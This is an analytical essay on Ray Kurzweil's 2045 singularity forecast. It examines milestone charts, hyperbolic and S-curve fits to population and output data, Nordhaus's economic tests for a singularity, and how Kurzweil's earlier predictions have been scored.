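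Kurzweil is right that an axis counting back from the present cannot show the future. But Drum extended the line only through the three decades up to the present, and the weekly inventions it implied had not appeared. Kurzweil's preferred chart doesn't give a date either, because adoption times that fall exponentially never reach zero.

### Who chooses the events?

A line with a slope of 1 can also come from the way people remember history. Someone might list three important events from the past ten years, three from the 90 years before that, and three from the 900 years before that. The gaps would be roughly three, 30 and 300 years, and the points would form Kurzweil's line whether or not change had sped up. Kelly, writing on The Technium, imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing the same chart in 1800 and finding that the singularity was due that year.

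The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil's chart follows a single line of descent. It lists the appearance of mammals, primates and humans as innovations, but a biologist could find similar divisions in the ancestry of cows. By that measure, the ancestors of cows kept pace with ours for the first few billion years of the chart.

The World of Weird Things blog post *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009) asks why the chart includes stone tools, wheels and personal computers but leaves out aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and spaceflight. Adding those would shorten the recent gaps between milestones and make the acceleration look stronger. The objection still matters because, without a rule for what counts as a milestone, the gaps depend on who chooses the milestones.

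Kurzweil answered with another chart, based on 15 lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had collected most of this material for two of his own articles. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he wrote that he had looked for independent sources but "did not succeed very well".

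Modis had 14 lists. One, from the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, came without dates, so Modis added them himself. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses. He says the other 12 lists heavily influenced both of these. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list came with dates and covered the whole period. Most of the others came from specialists who concentrated on their own part of it. Kurzweil reached 15 lists by adding Modis's average of 13 of the 14, which counted the same data twice.

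Even 15 independent lists would show only that Kurzweil hadn't picked convenient events. The compilers all lived in the twentieth century and could easily share a habit of dividing recent history more finely. The lists also don't indicate what comes next. Boyer suggested two future milestones: human activities devastate other species and the environment, and then humans disappear.

### Modis's S-curve

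Modis thinks the same milestones point to a slowdown. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and he assumes that all milestones are equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is then inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. He fits a bell-shaped curve to the added complexity, so the total complexity follows an S-curve.

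In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis compares two forecasts based on his original list, which ended with the Internet in 1995. The S-curve puts the next five milestones in 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270 and 2515. An exponential puts them in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. He concludes that the exponential forecast failed, because no milestone comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy had appeared.

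This "exponential" grows with each milestone rather than with each year. Each gap between milestones is a little under half the one before, so in calendar time the forecast has a true singularity in about 2021. Modis's evidence therefore counts against a literal reading of the milestone chart, but not against the 2045 date, which Kurzweil calculated from the price of computing. Modis's evidence for the S-curve was also weak at first, since he found that both curves fitted about equally well except at the most recent data point.

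In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis revised his record, adding the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. It came 28 years after the 1995 milestone. The exponential had predicted a gap of about 14 years and his S-curve 38, so AI arrived ten years earlier than the S-curve predicted. He now expects the next milestone in about 2050 to 2052. His new data cover only the period since people domesticated fire, and 25 of the 128 entries came from a ChatGPT list that he checked and edited.

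Modis's turning point has moved too. In the original study, the S-curve's midpoint fell on the Internet, then the last milestone on the list. In the new one, it falls just before AI, now the last milestone. Modis criticizes Kurzweil because the "knee" of an exponential depends on where the observer stands, but the midpoint of his own curve has also stayed close to the present.

An S-curve fitted partway through a process can give a badly wrong ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis wrote that Internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population. More than 90% of Americans now use it. For world population, he got a ceiling of nine billion from twentieth-century data and 1.75 trillion from data going back to the time of Christ, though he admits the larger figure is very uncertain. Growth must stop somewhere, as he says, but we can't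 tell from that whether it has begun to slow.

### Korotayev finds a true infinity

A few pages after his milestone chart, Kurzweil printed a hyperbola to explain what mathematicians mean by a singularity. The Russian social scientist Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, points out that the milestone data follow essentially the same curve. Kurzweil called the trend exponential, but his chart shows a straight line on two logarithmic axes, which an exponential would not produce.

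Korotayev took the 27 milestones that Kurzweil had reproduced from Modis and divided one by each gap, which gives a rate in events per year. He then searched for the hyperbola that fitted these rates best:

events per year = 2.054/(2029 - t)

Here, t is the calendar year. The equation gives about one milestone per thousand years around AD 29, one per century around 1829, and infinitely many by 2029. Each gap is therefore about 49% of the time left to 2029, close to the half used in the example above.

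Korotayev reports that the equation explains 99.9% of the variation in the rates, but almost any list of events that thins out towards the distant past would produce a high figure. The ages on the list range from ten billion years to five years, and the gap between two past events can't be longer than the age of the earlier one.

The choice of 2029 also depends on very few events. The table uses the dates from Modis's list and shows each gap between them as a percentage of the time left until T, for three possible values of T.

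| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next, in years | If T is 2000 | If T is 2029 | If T is 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Democracy, city states | 2,437 | 997 | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 63% | 61% | 61% |
| Renaissance, printing | 539 | 314 | 58% | 55% | 54% |
| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% | 49% | 46% |
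| Modern physics, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 50% | 39% | 34% |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% | 57% | 47% |

If the milestones followed a hyperbola, each gap would be a roughly constant percentage of the time left before T. Moving T from 2029 to 2045 noticeably changes only the last few rows, and their percentages stay within the 34% to 75% range found earlier in the list. We therefore can't use the milestones to choose between 2029 and 2045. Even the case against 2000 depends mainly on the 45-year gap before the Internet.

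Korotayev's best argument comes from a list of 20 turning points that the physicist Alexander Panov compiled in Moscow. Panov and Modis worked independently and had no source in common. For the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten events and Panov seven, and few of them match. Yet Panov's list gives almost the same hyperbola as Modis's list, and Panov's reaches infinity in 2027. Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about such lists until he saw this agreement.

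The agreement is good evidence that neither man tailored his list to produce the curve, but it doesn't rule out a shared habit of dividing recent times more finely. If anything, such a habit is more plausible because the lists contain different events with similar spacing. Panov's own calculation, in which each phase of history is shorter than the last by a constant factor of about 2.7, put the infinity in 2004. Changing the method therefore moves the date by 23 years, even with the same list.

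*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) offers a possible mechanism for the hyperbola. If new things come from combining existing ones, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of things. Growth in separate steps stays finite, as it does with Ord's rounds of a fixed minimum length. The paper therefore attributes the infinity to the continuous approximation and warns against using its fitted values for long-term predictions.

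They also examined United States patents, which don't require anyone to pick milestones. The number of patents grew very rapidly until about 1860 and roughly exponentially after that. Patents differ greatly in value, and patent laws change, but this record shows no sign of hyperbolic growth for more than a century.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The most famous literal infinity concerns people rather than inventions. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They fitted estimates of world population from AD 1 to 1958 with the equation

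N = 179 billion/(2026.87 - t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola. Its growth rate rises in proportion to the population, so twice as many people grow twice as fast in percentage terms. The authors suggested that people who communicate can cooperate against nature, which makes a larger population more effective.

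The decimal .87 corresponds to the middle of November. The exact day was partly a joke, since the paper's margin of error was five and a half years. As of early October 2026, that Friday is about five weeks away, and the world has a little over eight billion people.

Population growth peaked in the 1960s at slightly more than 2% a year and has since fallen below 1%. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017) lists how long the world took to add each billion people. The table compares those figures with a rounded version of the equation that Korotayev uses, 215 billion/(2027 - t). The actual figure for the eighth billion comes from the United Nations.

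| Billion added | Actual years | Years on the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 130 | 108 |
| Third | 29 | 36 |
| Fourth | 15 | 18 |
| Fifth | 13 | 11 |
| Sixth | 12 | 7 |
| Seventh | 13 | 5 |
| Eighth | 12 | 4 |

On the hyperbola, each additional billion people takes less time than the last, but each billion since the fifth has actually taken 12 or 13 years. The rounded equation gives eight billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.2 billion, and 108 billion for 2025. The original equation gave lower figures, so the 1990 population of 5.3 billion was still above its prediction of 5.0 billion. A growth law can therefore look accurate for decades after the forces behind it have begun to weaken.

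Modis attributes the slowdown mainly to rising living standards, which give people things they would rather do than have more children. The Slate Star Codex essay *1960* describes this as a broken feedback loop. For most of history, more people produced more inventions, which made it possible to feed still more people. From around 1960, greater wealth no longer led to faster population growth.

The summary under the title of von Foerster and his colleagues' article said that the population would approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown" over the previous two millennia. They did not expect the population to become infinite, and they called for a way of controlling it. Korotayev takes their real implication to be that a centuries-old pattern was about to end. That reading is generous, since the article's title includes the word "Doomsday", but the article did state its condition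 explicitly, and population growth stopped meeting that condition within about a decade.

### Is agreement with 2045 evidence?

Two later studies put the infinity closer to Kurzweil's date. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001), Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted power laws, some with added oscillations, to population, economic output and share prices. They found a common critical date of 2052, give or take ten years. They expected an abrupt change to a new regime around then and suggested that the transition had already begun, because population growth had peaked in about 1970.

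David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) uses estimates of world economic output going back to 10,000 BC. In his model, output almost certainly becomes infinite eventually. The model allows for random shocks, so it gives a range of dates for this, with a median of 2047. Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, but he takes the result as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run and could grow explosively, perhaps through AI, or collapse if it exhausts natural resources.

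Nielsen fits historical data with an equation of the form 1/(a - kt), which becomes infinite when t equals a/k, though he does not forecast an infinity. His constants for world population put that point at 2045, which happens to be Kurzweil's date. His constants for world economic output, from the same collection of historical data, put it at 1979.

| Data | Fit | Date of the infinity |
|---|---|---|
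| Economic output since AD 1 | Nielsen | 1979 |
| Panov's turning points | Panov | 2004 |
| Population, AD 1 to 1958 | Von Foerster and colleagues | November 2026 |
| Panov's turning points | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Modis's milestones | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Population since AD 1 | Nielsen | 2045 |
| Economic output since 10,000 BC | Roodman | 2047 (median) |
| Population, output and share prices | Johansen and Sornette | 2042 to 2062 |

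Several of these dates are close to 2045, but they are far from independent. Four of the fits use population or output over the same two millennia, and a fifth uses both. Estimates of ancient and medieval output are largely population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per person, so they partly repeat the population data. Korotayev's date of 2029 comes from the milestones on Kurzweil's chart. Panov's list has separate sources but covers much the same history.

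The method also usually gives a date in this century when applied to twentieth-century population data. On a simple hyperbola, the yearly growth rate equals one divided by the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity. A population growing at 1% to 2% a year is therefore 50 to 100 years from that point, whatever the cause of its growth. So a match with Kurzweil's date to within a decade or two isn't surprising.

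Korotayev argues that the hyperbolas for milestones and population describe the same underlying process. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin showing that the population grew about 2.5 to 2.8 times between successive turning points, while the gaps between them shrank by a similar factor. Bellina and colleagues call this a mistake, because one hyperbola describes the size of the population and the other describes the rate at which milestones occur. The total number of milestones rises only logarithmically, by about three for every tenfold reduction in the time left before the singularity.

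If Korotayev is right about the link, it counts against Kurzweil, because population left its hyperbola by the early 1970s and the pace of major inventions should have begun to slow as well. Korotayev himself finds no reason to expect technology to speed up by orders of magnitude around 2029, and he reads the infinity as a turning point after which change gradually slows. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* likewise does not expect the hyperbolic trend to continue. A turning point in the 2020s is nearly the opposite of a singularity in 2045, even though the dates are close.

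## How could anyone tell that the threshold had been crossed?

The test for a mathematical singularity comes from the equation itself, which can be solved for the date when the value becomes infinite. Kurzweil's threshold needs a separate test, and he has never settled on one. He has offered several criteria over the years, and the world could meet some of them without meeting others.

### Kurzweil's own criteria

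The easiest criterion to measure is the one from 2005, which requires the computers built in a year to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Economists could estimate this from chip sales and speeds. They would have to agree on what counts as a calculation and how much computing a brain does, but on Kurzweil's curve a tenfold disagreement moves the date by only two or three years.

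However, the world could meet this criterion while ordinary life went on much as before. The cost of a calculation fell about seven-trillionfold between 1850 and 2006, yet American output per person kept growing at around 2% a year. Single machines have also passed estimates of the brain's capacity without any obvious effect. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, put that capacity at about 10^18 calculations per second and expected supercomputers to reach it by 2017. Frontier, a supercomputer that runs scientific simulations at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached that speed in 2022.

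Kurzweil mainly defines the Singularity as change too fast for unenhanced humans to follow, but this definition gives no unit for measuring the speed of change. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter about him, quotes his forecast that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, but nobody knows how to count a year of progress. It is also unclear who must be unable to keep up, since even today no scientist can read everything published in a large field.

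To measure this criterion, a panel could predict a fixed list of outcomes for the following year, such as prices, scientific results and the most common jobs, and repeat the exercise annually. If its accuracy collapsed across many subjects and stayed low, that would be evidence of a real limit to foresight. Wars and pandemics also ruin forecasts, so one bad year would prove little. Even a lasting collapse might not disturb daily life, and Kurzweil once said that people who stayed biological wouldn't really notice the singularity.

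His third criterion is that people multiply their intelligence by merging with machines, a billion times in some versions and many millions of times in the 2024 book. Researchers could count the brain implants in use and the computing power connected to them, but neither figure would measure intelligence. A person linked to a million brains' worth of hardware through a channel no faster than speech would be in much the same position as someone talking to a chatbot.

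It is also hard to say where using a machine ends and merging with it begins. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil sees the merger as the next step in a trend that already includes phones and pacemakers. A usable test would have to specify what kind of connection counts and how many people must have it. If a few hundred wealthy people had such a connection in 2045, their lives might be transformed while everyone else's stayed the same.

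Bess thinks that grand visions of history like Kurzweil's are "neither verifiable nor falsifiable", because checking them would require a view from outside history. That fairly describes Kurzweil's belief that intelligence is destined to fill the universe. But his claims about computers and brains in 2045 are ordinary predictions, which could be checked if he made them precise enough.

### When does cheap computing speed up growth?

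Economic growth is a more promising measure, since statisticians already track it and it has some connection to how people live. But Kurzweil's best evidence concerns the price of computing, and a falling price doesn't necessarily raise growth.

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that very cheap computing may add little to growth if people spend a shrinking share of their money on it. He discussed Kurzweil's book in *The singularity and the knife-edge* and *Singularity draft review*, and was scathing about much of it but thought its appeal to Moore's law worth taking seriously.

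The result depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If it is above one, total spending on computing rises when the price falls, because people buy so much more of it. If it is below one, total spending falls. For example, a household that needs one calculator won't buy a thousand of them when calculators become a thousand times cheaper.

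The table gives a simple illustration. Computing starts with 2% of all spending, and its price relative to everything else halves every two years for 20 years. Its contribution to growth is its share of spending multiplied by its rate of improvement. (The calculation uses the elasticity of substitution between computing and other goods, a close relative of the elasticity of demand.)

| Elasticity | Computing's share of spending after 20 years | Percentage points it adds to yearly growth by then |
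|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.7 |
| 1.25 | 10% | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 14 |

Computing becomes about a thousand times cheaper in every row, but its effect on growth ranges from almost nothing to an economic upheaval. Its contribution stays steady only if the elasticity is close to one, which is the knife-edge in Quiggin's title. So even if Kurzweil's price curve had held exactly, nobody could have told from it whether a transformation was coming.

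### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus made the fullest attempt at a test in a 2021 economics journal paper. He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in less than four years, compared with 23 years at 3%.

In his model, businesses produce goods with labour and with "information capital", meaning computers and software. Labour grows slowly, while information capital keeps improving and businesses can always make more of it. If they can substitute it for labour easily enough (an elasticity above one), they use more and more of it, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. The growth rate of output, g, then approaches

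g = h + s(Y/K)

where h is the yearly improvement in information capital, s is the share of output that people save and invest, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Because Y/K itself grows at the rate h, the growth rate rises exponentially. Output therefore follows a double exponential, like Kurzweil's curve for computing. Nordhaus calls this growth "unbounded", but output is finite at every date.

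If the elasticity is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck and better computers eventually stop mattering. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth in Nordhaus's simulation looks unremarkable for about 70 years and then shoots up. Wages also soar, although workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero.

Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and added one for consumer spending, then applied them to American data.

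| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share on goods whose prices fall fastest | A slight shift the other way, which cost at most 0.1 percentage points of growth a year | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | 1.3% a year on average from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | Negative |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
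| Capital goods become cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Down 1.5% a year in the 1990s, but only 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| The stock of capital grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output | Negative |
| Information capital makes up a rising share of all capital | Software, research and similar assets rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
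| Wages grow ever faster | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% from 2000 to 2013 | Negative |

Five of the seven tests were negative. For the two positive ones, Nordhaus estimated how long the trends would take to reach the levels at which growth in his simulation passes 20%. Capital's share of income would reach the required 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. He tentatively concluded that the singularity is not near and suggested repeating the tests as new data arrive.

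One objection is that official statistics miss the value of free digital services. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that a productivity boom in Silicon Valley was going unmeasured. Nordhaus estimated the unmeasured value of personal time on the Internet at about 0.7% of American output in 2015. Including it would raise yearly growth since 1995 by only 0.04 percentage points. Both positive tests use shares at current prices, so errors in measuring quality hardly affect them.

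The projected dates are less reliable than the tests. Nordhaus extended the trends at their past rates, but in his model the shift towards capital speeds up as capital accumulates, so 2100 is probably somewhat late even if the model is right. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that growth accelerates in the model even though the rate of innovation stays constant. The model therefore leaves out the feedback in which AI speeds up AI research. If that feedback became strong within a few years, trends from earlier decades would give little warning.

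Evidence since 2015 is mixed. The American economy grew by between 2% and 3% in both 2024 and 2025, far below 20%. Spending on AI looks more like what Nordhaus was watching for. By Epoch AI's figures, spending on AI chips rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025 even as computing became cheaper. Spending would rise this way if the elasticity were above one, but demand also grew because AI software became more useful. AI chip purchases were still less than 0.2% of world output in 2025.

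A small economy can grow very fast without a singularity. Guyana's grew by more than 60% in 2022 because oil production was expanding. A growth test therefore makes sense only for the world or a very large economy, and only if the growth lasts for several years. Even then, most of the new output might be machines built for other machines, with little change in what households consume. That seems unlikely to continue for long, so sustained growth of 20% would be better evidence of a transformed society than any count of calculations. It still wouldn't show that people had merged with machines or could no longer follow events.

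### Has the singularity already begun?

Altman had made a similar claim before his July 2026 remark that we are now in the singularity. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also said in early 2026 that the singularity had begun.

None of Kurzweil's criteria supports these statements. A year of AI chip sales at the late-2025 rate falls short of his 2005 computing criterion by a factor of about 2.5 trillion. No brain implant measurably increases anyone's intelligence, let alone a millionfold. Change that people can't follow is harder to rule out, but Altman's essay describes nearly the opposite, with people soon treating each new wonder as routine.

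Kurzweil uses "event horizon" to mean a limit of foresight, while Altman seems to mean a point of no return. Altman says the world is already past it, and then predicts that AI will produce novel insights in 2026 and that robots may do useful work in the physical world in 2027. He adds that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, though it is one smooth curve. Kelly makes the same argument against treating any part of an exponential as special, and it leaves no clear starting point for the takeoff that Altman says has begun.

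A sympathetic reader could take both men to mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research. That claim is reasonable and has some evidence behind it, but it describes the start of a process, while Kurzweil's 2045 forecast is about the result. If people call both "the Singularity", supporters could declare the forecast correct almost 20 years early, and critics could call it wrong because life in 2026 is still recognizable.

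Something similar happened to one of Kurzweil's earlier predictions. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie recalls that Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming so small that they would be part of people's clothing and surroundings. By 2010, smartphones and tablets were everywhere, and on a generous reading they fulfilled the prediction. But Rennie points out that BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002, so on that reading the prediction had already come true when Kurzweil made it.

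### Why do scores of his predictions differ so much?

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, made many specific predictions for 2009 and 2019. Several people have scored them, with very different results. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. The first two groups together give his often-quoted accuracy of 86%.

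Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, organized an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and reported it in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He divided the predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A separate group of volunteers on the website Youtopia gave harsher ratings.

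Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. In *futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu checked Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7% of them accurate, the lowest score.

| Predictions | Judge | Number | Right or nearly right | False or weakly false |
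|---|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009 | Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | no comparable figure |
| For 2009 | Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | no comparable figure |
| For 2009 | Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| For 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| For 2019 | Armstrong's volunteers | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Wikipedia's list | Luu | not stated | 7% | no comparable figure |

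The first four rows concern the same book and the same year, yet the number of predictions varies from 108 to 172. The way an assessor divides the predictions affects the score. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A participant in Armstrong's study marked the first part false and the second true. Counting the two parts separately gives a score of 50%, even though the only ambitious part was wrong.

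Much of the remaining disagreement is about what words mean. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and he marked this correct because he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. He also predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and his evidence included iPods pinned to blouses and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Most of Armstrong's volunteers presumably thought the prediction required more than that.

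Kurzweil also allowed for delays, counting a prediction as "essentially correct" if it seemed likely to come true within a year or two. He defended this with a scene from his film, in which an AI fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He wrote that he would lose his bet on 2029, but his vision of the future would still be essentially correct, because his critics expected the achievement to take centuries if it happened at all. He has a point about the larger disagreement, but he calls his law of accelerating returns a tool for getting the timing of inventions right, so delays should count against it.

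The outside scores aren't neutral either. Volunteers may not know about obscure products that existed, and a sceptic can interpret a vague prediction as freely as Kurzweil can. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, since the predictions were not simple yes-or-no questions. He called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". That seems about right, although nobody has a good way to calculate how many such predictions would come true by chance.

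The 2019 ratings also show that specific predictions are easier to judge. The volunteers were unanimous about only five statements, all about convincing virtual reality or three-dimensional phone calls, and rated all five false. They rated as most accurate the statement that the human underclass would still be an issue.

### What the record can say about 2045

These percentages do not give the probability of a singularity in 2045. Many of the predictions depended on the same assumptions, so one mistake about virtual reality produced several failures. Most of them also concerned products and social habits, which are harder to predict than the price of computing.

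Armstrong's volunteers rated 42% of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions at least weakly true, but only 24% of his twenty-year ones, and he published the 2045 forecast 40 years ahead. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote in 2020 that he tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology, while his predictions about software were generally much better. If this continues, human-level AI could arrive near his date, but the nanobots meant to connect it to people's brains could come much later.

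Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing can be checked because he did state a numerical threshold. In 2001 he wrote that medical progress was adding almost half a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual gain at the time at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. The threshold was not reached by 2011, and Luu found a 2016 forecast in which Kurzweil had moved it to 2029. By April 2026 he was giving 2032. He has never moved the date for the singularity, but nobody has been able to check it in the same way.

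Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test is a better model for the 2045 forecast because it has detailed rules, and the forecast has nothing comparable. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor put up $20,000, which will go, with interest, to a foundation of the winner's choice. Under the rules they negotiated, Kapor wins if no computer has passed the test by 2029, however close the machines have come.
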